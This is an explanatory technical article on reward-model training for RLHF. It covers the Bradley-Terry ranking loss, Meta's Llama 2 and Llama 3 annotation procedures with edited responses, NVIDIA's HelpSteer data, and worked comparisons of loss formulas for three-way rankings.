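# Reward modelling with three-way preference rankings and edited responses

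## What does a reward model learn from a human comparison?

A reward model is a language model that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, the score. Developers train it to score the responses people prefer higher than the ones they like less. Reward models are part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a set of methods that helped turn raw language models into assistants such as ChatGPT. The training data are comparisons in which an annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. The better one is called the chosen response and the other the rejected response. The language model that writes the responses, and that developers want to improve, is called the policy.

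*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) illustrates the purpose of such training by comparing how two models continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, before any such training, gave George W. Bush's name and then continued with the governor of Florida, a gambling law and a note on the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had been trained with RLHF and related methods, gave the name and the dates of his time in office, and stopped. Most people see at once which answer is better, but few could write down a general rule for telling good answers from bad ones, so the reward model is used in place of such a rule.

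### Why comparisons and not grades

When people grade each response, say from 1 to 5, instead of comparing responses, their grades are inconsistent. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook, points out that different people give the same response different grades, and so does one person on different days. A harsh marker and a lenient one can still agree on which of two responses is better.

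*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) introduced the modern form of the method, using simulated robots and Atari games instead of text. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and picked the better clip, which took them three to five seconds on average. The team found that people gave comparisons more easily than numerical scores in some domains, and that comparisons were just as useful for learning. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, although it is unclear how anyone would write a reward for that by hand. The annotator only has to recognise a good backflip. Lambert likewise notes that, for text, telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

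Meta's main reason for choosing two-way comparisons for Llama 2, its 2023 family of models, was more practical, as they allowed the greatest variety of prompts (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023, *LLAMA 2*). Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons.

It is less clear whether comparisons also produce a better reward model. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports what it describes as the first matched test of grades and comparisons. Annotators graded two responses on a five-point scale and also stated which one they preferred, and how strongly. When the two helpfulness grades were equal, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases, so the comparisons captured differences that the grades missed. Even so, the two kinds of data produced reward models with almost equal scores on RewardBench, which tests how often a model scores the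 better of two responses higher. The best model trained on grades scored 93.0. The best model trained from scratch on comparisons scored 92.7 using both the direction and the strength of each preference, compared with 91.5 using direction alone.

Comparisons are also noisy. Wang and colleagues had three to five people label most pairs independently, and the raw labels agreed only moderately, with a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.489, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They raised this to 0.878 by discarding outlying labels and the pairs on which annotators split. Even then, a label records only which response someone picked, following instructions and probably in a hurry. It doesn't show that the response is correct. An annotator may reward a confident tone in a wrong answer, according to another textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), and sometimes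 both responses are wrong and the chosen one is just less wrong.

### Replacing the next word with one number

An ordinary language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a list of numbers called the hidden state, and a final layer converts that list into a probability for every token that could come next. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so its final layer has 32,000 outputs.

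To make a reward model, developers replace that final layer with a much smaller one, which multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the results to get the score. They usually compute the score at the last token, because the network has processed the whole prompt and response only at that point. Llama 2's reward models kept the rest of the architecture unchanged. Touvron and colleagues also started them from checkpoints (saved copies) of the chat model, so that the reward and chat models would contain the same knowledge. They feared that a mismatch could lead the reward model to favour made-up facts.

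Training a reward model requires two responses at a time. Once trained, the model can score a single response, though that doesn't settle what the score means by itself.

### The Bradley-Terry model

The annotator's label records which response they preferred, but doesn't score either one. To train a reward model on these labels, developers need an assumption about how scores relate to choices, and nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952. It gives every item a positive strength, and the probability that an item wins a comparison is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. For example, an item of strength 3 has a 75% chance of beating an item of strength 1.

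A network's output can be negative, so the strength of a response is taken to be exp(r), where r is its score. That gives

P(chosen beats rejected) = exp(r(chosen)) / [exp(r(chosen)) + exp(r(rejected))]

Dividing the top and the bottom by exp(r(chosen)) leaves

P(chosen beats rejected) = 1 / [1 + exp(−gap)] = σ(gap)

where the reward gap is r(chosen) − r(rejected) and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points between two players gives an estimate of the chance that one beats the other.

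The loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, follows from maximum likelihood. Developers look for the network weights that make the recorded choices, all taken together, as probable as possible. If the choices are independent, their joint probability is a product with one factor per pair. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and flipping the sign turns a maximum into a minimum. Each pair then contributes

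loss = −log σ(gap) = log[1 + exp(−gap)]

This is the pairwise ranking loss. The second form is the same function written differently, and both turn up in the literature.

The loss depends only on the gap between two responses' scores. Adding 100 to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the gaps unchanged, and therefore the probabilities and losses too. The constant can differ between prompts because the loss never compares responses to different prompts. This is why annotators don't need to agree on what a "4" means. A single score is also close to meaningless on its own. The best reward model of Wang and colleagues gave the RewardBench responses scores from −33.50 to 2.654, and a score of −5 on that scale could belong to the best response to one prompt and the worst response to another. Christiano and colleagues shifted their rewards to have an average of zero.

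(The freedom covers shifts only. Doubling all the scores doubles the gaps, and a predicted probability of 0.73 becomes 0.88.)

### What one pair does to the scores

Training lowers the loss by small steps along its gradient, that is, the rate at which the loss changes as each score changes. For the pairwise ranking loss the gradient is short:

change in loss per unit of r(chosen) = −(1 − σ(gap))

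change in loss per unit of r(rejected) = +(1 − σ(gap))

So a step pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down, equally hard, with a weight of one minus the probability that the reward model already gave to the annotator's choice. Suppose the chosen response scores 2 and the rejected one 1. The gap is 1, the predicted probability is 0.731, the loss is 0.313 and the weight is 0.269. If the two scores could move freely, a step of size 0.5 would take them to about 2.13 and 0.87, and the probability would rise to 0.78. The same arithmetic for other gaps:

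| Reward gap | Predicted probability of the annotator's choice | Loss | Gradient weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −2 | 0.119 | 2.127 | 0.881 |
| −1 | 0.269 | 1.313 | 0.731 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 | 0.047 |

Pairs that the reward model has in the wrong order affect its training the most. Pairs that it already orders correctly by a wide margin have almost no effect, but their weight never reaches zero, so training on a single pair forever would increase the gap between its two scores without limit.

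Disagreement among annotators keeps the reward gap between two responses from growing without limit. Suppose three in four annotators prefer response A to response B. For every four labels, three push the gap up with weight 1 − σ(gap) and one pushes it down with weight σ(gap). These balance when σ(gap) = 0.75, which is a gap of log 3, or about 1.10. In the ideal case, then, the reward gap is the logarithm of the odds that people pick one response over the other, here three to one. A large gap doesn't necessarily mean that one response is much better, since a tiny improvement that everybody notices produces a larger gap than a big one that people argue about.

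Real datasets rarely have enough labels on one pair to reach that balance for each pair separately. It has to come from labels on similar pairs, which affect each other's scores because all scores depend on the same network weights. Each training step changes those weights according to the difference between the two responses, and whatever the responses have in common largely cancels out. The remaining difference could be in accuracy, length or tone. Only a large variety of pairs can separate these, because the loss does not distinguish between them.

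The results are only moderately accurate. On held-out pairs from Meta's own helpfulness data, the Llama 2 helpfulness reward model agreed with the annotator 63.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. In many of those pairs, the two responses were similar in quality.

The Bradley-Terry model is an approximation. One number per response cannot represent a circular preference, in which people favour A over B, B over C and C over A. The formula also implies that mistakes become vanishingly rare as the gap between two scores grows, but a tired annotator sometimes clicks the wrong button even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that annotators answered at random 10% of the time. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) found that reward models built as ordinary classifiers generally beat Bradley-Terry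 ones on two public datasets, although it used an existing reward model rather than human judgement as the standard of truth. Bradley-Terry remains the most common choice, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

### What the scores are for

In rejection sampling, the policy writes several responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and developers train the policy on the highest-scoring one. The early chat versions of Llama 2 used only this method. In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores the policy's responses throughout training, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Developers also use scores to filter training data, but with a Bradley-Terry model they can only keep the best of several responses to the same prompt. A fixed cut-off across prompts would be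 unreliable because each prompt's scores can be shifted by an arbitrary constant.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. It trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves, with the same pairwise ranking loss, and for the score it substitutes

β × log(probability of the response under the policy / its probability under a frozen reference copy)

where β is a constant that controls how far the policy may move from the reference. As Lambert derives, this expression differs from the underlying reward only by a term that depends on the prompt. That term is a sum over every possible response, hopeless to compute, and it drops out because only gaps matter.

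In July 2024, Meta reported three changes to the standard method of training reward models, which it made for Llama 3. For some prompts, annotators edited the response they had chosen to improve it, and this third response ranks above the other two. Meta also put the prompt and all its responses in one training row, although the standard practice is to give each response its own row. Finally, it removed the margin term, a number that the Llama 2 loss subtracted from the reward gap based on how strongly the annotator preferred the chosen response.

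## How do annotators produce the rejected, chosen and edited responses?

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes Meta's procedure. An annotator talks to the models and, at each turn, compares two responses and states how much better the chosen one is. Meta also encourages annotators to edit the chosen response. When they do, the prompt has three ranked responses, with the edited one first, the chosen one second and the rejected one third.

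Here is an invented example. The prompt is "My train leaves at 14:10 and the journey takes 95 minutes. When do I arrive?"

| Response | Text (invented) |
| --- | --- |
| Edited | You will arrive at 15:45 if the train is on time. |
| Chosen | You will arrive at 15:45. Trains can run late for many reasons, so it is always wise to check for delays and to allow extra time. |
| Rejected | You will arrive at 15:05. |

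### One turn of the conversation

The two responses come from different models. Meta deploys several models for annotation after each round of training, and they can differ in training data and method, so one may be stronger at code, for instance. Using different models also makes the data more varied. In the example, one model got the sum wrong, while the other got it right but added unrequested advice. Two responses from the same model would probably share a mistake more often, and a reward model would learn little from a comparison between two wrong arrival times.

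Meta built some models partly to help collect annotations. It made a code expert by copying Llama 3 during pre-training (the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text) and training the copy on a trillion more tokens, over 85% of them code. Annotators used this expert for programming tasks. Meta trained a second copy on data that was 90% multilingual, and used it to help collect annotations in languages other than English until the main model had finished pre-training.

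After choosing, the annotator rates the chosen response as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "marginally better" than the rejected one. The annotator would probably rate a response with the correct arrival time "significantly better" than one with the wrong time. If both responses had given 15:45 and differed only in their advice about delays, the rating would more likely have been "slightly better" or "marginally better".

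Next, the annotator edits the chosen response. They can rewrite it by hand, in this case by deleting the sentence about delays and adding "if the train is on time". Or they can write feedback, such as "leave out the general advice", and have the model revise its own response. Meta doesn't report how often annotators used each method.

The annotator ranks the chosen response above the rejected one after comparing them, but the edited response ranks above the chosen one because someone set out to improve it. The procedure assumes that they succeeded. Meta describes no rating for the editing step, so the four rating levels apply only to the difference between the chosen and rejected responses.

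Annotators could instead write an ideal answer from scratch. Meta collected 27,540 examples this way for Llama 2, then stopped. Touvron and colleagues checked 180 of them by hand and were surprised to find that the model's own responses were often as good as the annotators'. They concluded that annotators' time was better spent on comparisons. Editing still requires some writing, but the annotator only has to write the part that the model got wrong.

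Conversations in the Llama 3 data average 3.8 turns, and Meta splits each one into one example per turn. If the annotator goes on to ask "And if the train is 20 minutes late?", that turn becomes a new example whose prompt includes the earlier conversation. General English accounts for 82% of the comparisons, coding for 7%, reasoning and tools for 6%, and other languages for 5%.

In one task in the general English part, annotators write a system prompt, which tells the model how to behave throughout a conversation, and then talk to the model to see whether it follows the prompt. In one of Meta's examples, the model has to act as a cheerful meal planner for a family of seven, plan two or three days at a time, use up leftovers and ask for approval before writing the shopping list. An otherwise good response can break one of these rules, so the annotator has to judge it against the whole conversation.

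### Which rankings Meta keeps

For both the reward model and DPO, Meta trains only on rankings in which the annotator rated the chosen response "significantly better" or "better". It discards the rest because the two responses are too similar.

Results from Llama 2 suggest why this might cost little. Its annotators used the same four levels, except that the lowest was called "negligibly better / unsure". Touvron and colleagues measured how often their reward models agreed with the annotator on held-out pairs at each level:

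| Preference rating | Helpfulness reward model, on helpfulness pairs | Safety reward model, on safety pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |

At the lowest level, the reward models did barely better than chance. This was at least partly because the responses differed little, since annotators also agreed with each other less often on similar pairs. The models may also have been too weak to detect real differences. Their 60.9% accuracy on "slightly better" pairs was still well above chance, so these pairs, which Meta later discarded, probably held some information. Meta had kept the near-equal pairs for Llama 2.

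The filter also depends on how annotators use the rating labels. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) describes 40,476 comparisons that NVIDIA collected on a similar scale ("slightly better", "better" and "much better", in either direction). Ratings clustered around "better" for the general, science and coding prompts, which one contractor's annotators handled, and around a tie for the multilingual prompts, which another contractor's annotators handled. The team suspects that the first contractor may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgements, though the multilingual prompts may also have been easier, leaving less room for one response to stand out. If the contractors are the reason, a filter like Meta's would discard far more of the second contractor's comparisons even where the responses differed just as much.

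The report is less clear about what happens to the edits. Meta writes of discarding samples, and a sample is a whole ranking. Taken literally, this means that when two responses are nearly equal, any edit of the better one is discarded too, even though the edited response might differ clearly from both and could be the most useful part of the ranking. Meta doesn't mention an exception for such cases.

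### Llama 2 had no editing step

For Llama 2, annotators wrote a prompt, chose between two responses and rated the difference, which completed the task. The responses came from two variants of the model, with different settings for how random their wording was. Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons this way in 14 weekly batches, compared with 122,387 in Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness comparisons.

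Annotators worked on helpfulness and safety separately, with different guidelines. For safety, they wrote prompts meant to provoke harmful answers and recorded which responses were safe. In 18% of the safety data only the chosen response was safe, in 47% both were, and in 35% neither was. Meta left out cases where the annotator preferred an unsafe response to a safe one. So in about a third of the safety data, the chosen response was only the better of two unsafe ones, and the data had no safe answer to that prompt, which an edit could have supplied.

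As the chat models improved, a growing share of the pairs also fell into the near-equal levels, since two good models often give equally good answers. With the Llama 3 filter, annotators would therefore spend more of their time in each successive batch on pairs that Meta then discards. One countermeasure is to ask harder questions. Meta made the prompts more complex as Llama 3 improved, to target areas where the model was still weak, and such prompts are probably also more likely to separate two strong models. For example, a request to plan a journey with three changes and a bicycle is more likely to separate them than a request to add 95 minutes to 14:10, which almost any current model can do.

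### Six rounds of collection

Meta ran this cycle six times. In each round, it collected new comparisons and trained a reward model on all the preference data available by then. It then used rejection sampling, typically generating 10 to 30 responses from the best recent model for each of the annotators' prompts. Meta fine-tuned the language model on the winning responses and other data, then trained it further with DPO. The resulting models wrote responses for the annotators in the next round.

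The reward model was trained on all the preference data, while DPO used mainly the most recent batches. Meta restricted DPO this way because recent responses resemble what the current policy writes. Suppose a first-round model made the mistake in the example, and by the fifth round the policy has stopped making it. Training the policy to avoid "15:05" would then change very little, and the training step would be better used on a mistake the policy still makes.

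A reward model, by contrast, has to score whatever the policy writes, good or bad, and an old comparison between 15:45 and 15:05 still teaches it correct arithmetic. It also needs new data. Touvron and colleagues warn that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly when the policy changes and starts writing responses unlike those in the training data, so they collected new comparisons before each new version of the chat model. But they saw no harm in keeping older data or data from other sources. They trained Llama 2's reward models partly on public comparisons between responses written by other models or people, and thought this variety might even make it harder for the policy to exploit weaknesses in the reward. Accuracy was also still rising with the amount of data when they stopped collecting.

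The same logic applies to edits, which stay in the reward model's training data for all later rounds. By the sixth round, the data includes corrections to responses from both the weak first-round model and the much stronger sixth-round model.

### Tools and images

Meta changed the procedure for conversations in which Llama 3 uses tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs Python code. A single answer may then take several messages. If the user asks when the next train from Paris reaches Lyon, the model writes a search query, receives the results, and then answers. Annotators therefore compare two candidates for each message the model writes. They choose one, or edit one if both have major problems, and the conversation continues from the chosen or edited message. Annotators cannot rank or edit what the tool returns.

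Editing also prevents one bad message from making the rest of the conversation useless. If both search queries name the wrong city, choosing the less bad one would still produce a useless timetable, and annotators would then be comparing answers based on it. Because the annotator edits a message instead of choosing between the two, this procedure doesn't by itself produce a ranking of three responses. At most it shows that the edited message is better than the original.

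Meta first trained the model on machine-generated examples of basic tool use so that annotators would have fewer messages to edit. It started with single questions, then moved on to longer conversations and finally to tasks that take several steps. It did not use rejection sampling for tools because this did not improve results on its tests.

For questions about images, annotators compared two responses on a seven-point scale and could then correct mistakes in the chosen one. The responses came from a pool of models that Meta updated every week. If the train times were in a photograph of a departure board, the chosen response might be clear and well organised but misread 14:10 as 14:16, and the annotator could fix it by changing one digit. Meta asked for such corrections because tasks with images leave little room for inaccuracy. But it made them optional, citing a trade-off between the volume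 and quality of the data. An annotator who spends time on edits completes fewer comparisons.

The image data also include pairs made automatically by the reverse process. Meta took good answers from its training data and had a language model insert small but important errors, such as a wrong colour or a slip in a calculation. In the train example, this would mean changing 15:45 to 15:35. The original served as the chosen response and the altered copy as the rejected one. Such pairs need no annotator, and their order is reliable as long as the original was correct and the change made it worse. However, the errors a language model inserts may differ from those the policy makes on its own. Meta covered some of the policy's own errors by also using responses that lost in rejection sampling as rejected examples.

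### What Meta did not publish

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* doesn't give the share of rankings that include an edit, referring only to "some prompts" and "a portion" of the data. A ranking of three responses contains three pairs, two of which include the edited response. An edited response would therefore appear in a sixth of all pairs if one ranking in ten had an edit, and in half of all pairs if half of the rankings did. Without the share, outsiders can't tell whether the edits had a small or very large influence on the reward model.

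The total number of comparisons is also missing, although Meta published it for Llama 2. The percentages for English, coding and other categories show only how the data are divided. There are also no figures for how much money or time an edit takes, so outsiders can't work out how many ordinary comparisons Meta gave up for each one. That would be the natural way to judge whether the editing step was worthwhile.

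Meta reviewed the quality of the data and gave annotators feedback on their work. But the report doesn't describe a blind test of the ranking, in which other people would compare the edited and chosen responses without knowing which was which. The person who made the edit is badly placed to judge it, because they have just decided what was wrong with the original. In the train example, some readers might prefer the chosen response because it reminds them to check for delays.

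### Editors who follow someone else's feedback

For NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), one group of annotators wrote feedback on responses, and a separate group edited the responses to follow it. NVIDIA collected the data to train one model to criticise responses and another to revise them. The data include no three-way rankings. The annotators worked on prompts that people had sent to chatbots, whereas Llama 2's annotators wrote their own.

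Three to five people review each response. Each writes 2 to 10 sentences, starting with how helpful the response is on a five-step scale from "not helpful" to "perfectly helpful". The team keeps the feedback of the three reviewers whose verdicts agree most and passes it to an editor. Responses that most reviewers found perfectly helpful aren't edited, because there is nothing useful to change, and neither are those that most found not helpful, because they would need rewriting from the beginning. In Meta's procedure for text, annotators can edit the response they chose, however good or bad it is.

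The data include feedback on 81,642 responses and edits of 14,461. More than 7,000 people from over 80 countries took part, and they were not allowed to use language models. The edits made responses 170 characters longer on average, mostly because editors added 782 characters to code responses, probably as comments, explanations and handling of unusual cases. Multilingual responses became 91 characters shorter, and responses to general prompts barely changed in length.

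In many early edits, the editors ignored the feedback and changed what they thought needed changing. Wang and colleagues sampled these disagreements and found that the reviewers were right much more often than the editors. They attribute this to incentives, since an editor who admits to a serious flaw has to fix it, while a reviewer loses nothing by pointing one out. Deleting text is also easier than writing it, and the rejected edits shortened the response by 122 characters on average, whereas the edits that followed the feedback lengthened it by 33.

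Meta's annotators face the same temptation, perhaps more strongly, because the person who finds a fault also has to fix it. In the train example, deleting the advice about delays takes a second. If the chosen response had instead contained a subtle error in a long calculation, the annotator could have avoided a lot of work by overlooking it and only tidying the wording, and the ranking would have been the same either way.

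The team had the faulty edits redone, which left 3,274 responses with both a good and a bad edit. An edit counts as good only if it keeps to the feedback. In one example, the prompt was "Tourism marriage" and the response listed eight aspects of destination weddings. A reviewer said the item on "unique experiences" was generic and unnecessary. The good edit removed only that item. The bad edit also cut the item on the local economy and added remarks on vendor prices and on marrying legally at home first. Some couples would find the bad edit more useful, but it went beyond the feedback.

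NVIDIA used these data to train a reward model for edits with the Bradley-Terry loss. It paired each good edit with a bad edit and with the unedited original response. No pair compared a bad edit with the original, so the data don't show whether a bad edit is better or worse than none. Meta's ranking treats even a bad edit as better than none, because it places every edited response above the chosen one.

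Wang and colleagues tried Meta's other method, in which the model revises its own response after feedback, with a Llama-based model with 70 billion parameters, although the feedback came from a trained model and not from a person. The score rose from 57.6 to 66.2 on AlpacaEval, a test with mostly easy questions. On Arena Hard, which uses difficult requests, it rose only from 85.0 to 85.4, well within the margin of error. Some of the revised responses began with "Here's the edited response:" or offered several alternatives. An annotator would presumably have caught these mistakes, and people may give better feedback, but the result is a reason to doubt that revising an answer to a hard question always improves it.

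Only the comparisons have a figure for agreement between annotators. Wang and colleagues report a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.890 after removing outlying labels and the pairs on which people disagreed strongly. The comparisons cover prompts and responses from the same collection as the feedback. The *HelpSteer3* paper gives no agreement figure for the edits. Such a figure would be hard to define because two people can improve the same response in different ways, but one can measure whether other people prefer the edited response.

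NVIDIA ran a small blind test of that kind on edits by its trained models. Eight of its own annotators compared ordinary responses with those from the feedback-and-edit system, in random order and with three people per prompt. Of 44 usable prompts, the edited response was better in 16, worse in 7 and about the same in 21. If coin flips had decided the 23 prompts with a winner, a split at least this uneven would occur about 9% of the time. The system had also written several drafts for each prompt, edited them all and used a reward model to pick the best, so part of its advantage may come from selection rather than editing. On Arena Hard, picking the best of 16 unedited responses scored 88.5. Picking the best of eight edited ones, which required about as much generated text, scored 91.0, and their error ranges just touch.

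## What does the ranking loss do with three ordered responses?

The pairwise ranking loss compares two scores, but a prompt with an edited response has three. Meta gives no formula for this case and says only that Llama 3's reward model uses Llama 2's training objective without the margin term. Touvron and colleagues define that objective for one chosen and one rejected response. Without the margin, it is the ordinary pairwise ranking loss.

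Meta gives one more hint in its description of its image reward model. It writes that it followed the same practice as for text and created "two or three pairs" in the order edited, chosen, rejected. Meta probably meant two or three responses, which is how it describes the text data, because the literal wording doesn't fit any obvious way of counting pairs. A ranking of three responses contains three pairs, or two if only neighbours in the ranking count. But editing was optional, and a comparison without an edited response contains only one pair.

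### Three possible formulas

Developers can apply the pairwise ranking loss to every pair in the ranking and add up the results:

loss = −log σ(r(edited) − r(chosen)) − log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) − log σ(r(edited) − r(rejected))

They can also drop the last term and keep only the adjacent pairs, meaning responses that are next to each other in the ranking:

loss = −log σ(r(edited) − r(chosen)) − log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

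Or they can treat the whole ranking as one event, using the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model to more than two items. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) describes it as a sequence of choices among the items not yet selected. With three responses, someone picks the best of the three and then the better of the remaining two. The probability of picking a response is exp(its score) divided by the sum of the same quantity over all responses still available:

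P(ranking) = exp(r(edited)) / [exp(r(edited)) + exp(r(chosen)) + exp(r(rejected))] × exp(r(chosen)) / [exp(r(chosen)) + exp(r(rejected))]

loss = −log P(ranking)

If nobody edited the chosen response, only the second fraction remains, which is the Bradley-Terry formula. The three losses therefore differ only for prompts with an edited response.

Adding the same number to every score leaves all three losses unchanged, as with ordinary comparisons. To stop the image reward model's scores from drifting, Meta added a penalty on the squared scores, averaged over each training batch.

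Meta probably summed the loss over all three pairs. This applies Llama 2's loss unchanged to each pair, and once the network has scored all three responses, the third pair takes almost no extra computation. But the Plackett-Luce loss also equals Llama 2's loss when there are only two responses, so Meta's one sentence on the objective doesn't rule it out.

### A worked example

Suppose that partway through training, the reward model scores the edited response 1.2, the chosen response 1.0 and the rejected response 0. The order is already right, but the edited and chosen scores are close.

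| Pair | Reward gap | Loss | Gradient weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edited over chosen | 0.2 | 0.598 | 0.450 |
| Chosen over rejected | 1.0 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| Edited over rejected | 1.2 | 0.263 | 0.231 |

Each pair pushes its winner's score up and its loser's score down, both with the weight in the last column. The edited response wins twice, so its score gets an upward push of 0.682 (all totals here are calculated from unrounded numbers). The rejected response loses twice, so its score gets a downward push of 0.500. The chosen response gets an upward push of 0.269 for beating the rejected response and a downward push of 0.450 for losing to its own edit, which leaves a net downward push of 0.181.

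Plackett-Luce gives a similar result. The probability of picking the edited response first is 0.472, and the probability of then picking the chosen response over the rejected one is 0.731. Their product is 0.345, which gives a loss of 1.065. The first pick pushes the chosen response's score down by 0.386, which is that response's probability of being picked first. The second pick pushes the score up by 0.269, leaving a net downward push of 0.117.

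The table below compares the formulas. The last three columns give the derivative of the loss with respect to each score. Training moves a score in the opposite direction to its derivative, so a score with a negative derivative rises.

| Loss | Value | Edited | Chosen | Rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chosen and rejected only (no edit) | 0.313 | none | −0.269 | +0.269 |
| Adjacent pairs | 0.911 | −0.450 | +0.181 | +0.269 |
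| All three pairs, summed | 1.175 | −0.682 | +0.181 | +0.500 |
| All three pairs, averaged | 0.392 | −0.227 | +0.060 | +0.167 |
| Plackett-Luce | 1.065 | −0.528 | +0.117 | +0.411 |

Training lowers the score of a response that the annotator preferred, but only the gaps between scores matter, and the rejected score falls faster. If the scores could move freely, a step of size 0.5 on the summed loss for all three pairs would take them to 1.54, 0.91 and −0.25. The gap between the chosen and rejected responses would grow from 1.00 to 1.16, compared with 1.27 without the edit, so in this example the edit slows the separation of the two original responses.

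Whether the chosen response's score rises or falls depends on where it lies between the other two scores. With either of the pair-based losses, the upward and downward pushes balance at the halfway point, which is 0.6 in this example. With Plackett-Luce, they balance at about 0.73. A chosen response that scored 0.3 would therefore rise under all three losses. None of the formulas accounts for how much the edit improved the response, so correcting a comma has the same effect as correcting a calculation if the scores are the same.

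In practice the scores can't move independently, because they all come from one network and the edited response usually shares much of its text with the chosen one. In the train example, both give the correct arrival time of 15:45, the rejected response gives 15:05, and only the chosen response contains the general advice about delays. Suppose for simplicity that each of these features adds the same amount to the score of every response that contains it. With all three pairs, "15:45" is pushed up by 0.682 through the edited response and down by 0.181 through the chosen one, a net 0.500 up. The advice about delays gets only the downward push of 0.181. So the penalty on the chosen response mainly affects the advice that the annotator removed, and the correct arrival time still gains.

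Under the same simplification, "15:45" gets a push of 0.269 from the adjacent pairs alone. It would get the same push without any edit, because comparing the edited and chosen responses can't affect a feature they share. Adding the third pair raises the push to 0.500 because it counts the annotator's choice of 15:45 over 15:05 a second time.

### Three pairs from two decisions

The annotator made only two decisions, choosing one response over another and then editing the chosen one. Nobody compared the edited response with the rejected one. We can infer that the edited response is preferred to the rejected one if the edit was an improvement and preferences aren't circular.

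Summing the loss over all three pairs treats them as independent comparisons. Three independent comparisons have eight possible outcomes, two of which are circular and so can't occur in a ranking. When all scores are equal, each outcome has a probability of one in eight, so the six possible rankings have a total probability of three quarters and the circular outcomes have the remaining quarter. Plackett-Luce divides the whole probability among the six rankings.

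Double counting makes some annotation mistakes more harmful. Suppose the annotator does the sum wrong, prefers the response with 15:05 and then tidies up its wording. Two responses with the wrong time now rank above the one with the right time, so two of the three pairs train the reward model to prefer the wrong time. If the loss used only adjacent pairs, just one pair would do so. Comparing the edited response with the rejected one still adds some information, though, because it shows the network the same difference in a second wording.

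The number of pairs also affects how much each prompt counts. Early in training, when the scores are nearly equal, an ordinary comparison has a loss of 0.693. A ranking with an edit has a loss of 1.386 with adjacent pairs, 1.792 with Plackett-Luce and 2.079 with all three pairs, so it counts up to three times as much as an ordinary comparison.

Developers can introduce this weighting unintentionally. The sample code in Lambert's book averages the loss over all pairs in a batch. When each prompt has one pair, every prompt counts equally, but if some prompts have three, those prompts get triple weight. The simplest fix is to average within each ranking first, as in the fourth row of the table.

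Averaging gives the annotator's original comparison a third of the weight it would have had without the edit, even though the edit doesn't make the comparison less reliable. A compromise would be to multiply the sum of the three pairs' losses by two thirds. When the responses have equal scores, a ranking would then count twice as much as an ordinary comparison, once for each of the annotator's two decisions. Meta doesn't report how it weighted the rankings.

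### How OpenAI handled longer rankings

The problem of overlapping pairs was more serious in an earlier project. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. To collect comparisons faster, OpenAI had annotators rank between four and nine responses to each prompt, which gave between 6 and 36 pairs. Annotators first rated each response from 1 to 7 and then sorted them, with ties where two seemed equally good. OpenAI left tied pairs out of training.

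When the InstructGPT team shuffled all the pairs together and trained on them as separate examples, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, matching the training examples so closely that it did worse on new ones. In a ranking of nine, each response appears in eight pairs, so one pass can mean eight separate updates on the same text. It takes little repetition to make a reward model overfit. InstructGPT's overfitted quickly when the team trained it for more than one pass, although changing the learning rate (the size of the training steps) by up to 50% made little difference. Training for one pass is still the most common practice, according to Lambert.

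OpenAI's solution was to keep all the pairs from one prompt together in a single update and to divide their total loss by the number of pairs. For a ranking of K responses this gives

loss = 1 / [K(K − 1)/2] × sum over all pairs of −log σ(score of the better response − score of the worse one)

Each batch had 64 prompts and so up to 2,304 pairs. The network needed to process each response only once, because its score could be reused in every pair that included it. OpenAI reports that the overfitting disappeared and that accuracy on held-out data was much better, but doesn't say by how much. In a separate test, reward models matched the preferences of the annotators whose data they had trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of other annotators 69.6% of the time. The annotators agreed with each other at a similar rate, 72.6%.

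With three responses, the repetition is milder. Each response appears in two pairs, so shuffling the pairs would lead to two updates per response instead of eight. But the edited and chosen responses share much of their text, and together they appear four times in the three pairs. If the edit is light, the network would train on almost the same text four times in one pass, as often as in a ranking of five separate responses. The argument for keeping the pairs together therefore still applies, and Meta's single-row training does this automatically.

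Dividing by the number of pairs also had a different effect at OpenAI, where every prompt had a ranking of at least four responses, so it mostly stopped rankings of nine from dominating rankings of four. In Meta's data, it would determine how much prompts with an edited response count relative to prompts with a single comparison.

### Pairs or whole rankings in theory

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) compares OpenAI's method of splitting rankings into pairs with fitting the Plackett-Luce model directly. The analysis assumes that annotators rank responses as Plackett-Luce describes and that the true reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, which corresponds to training only the last layer of the network.

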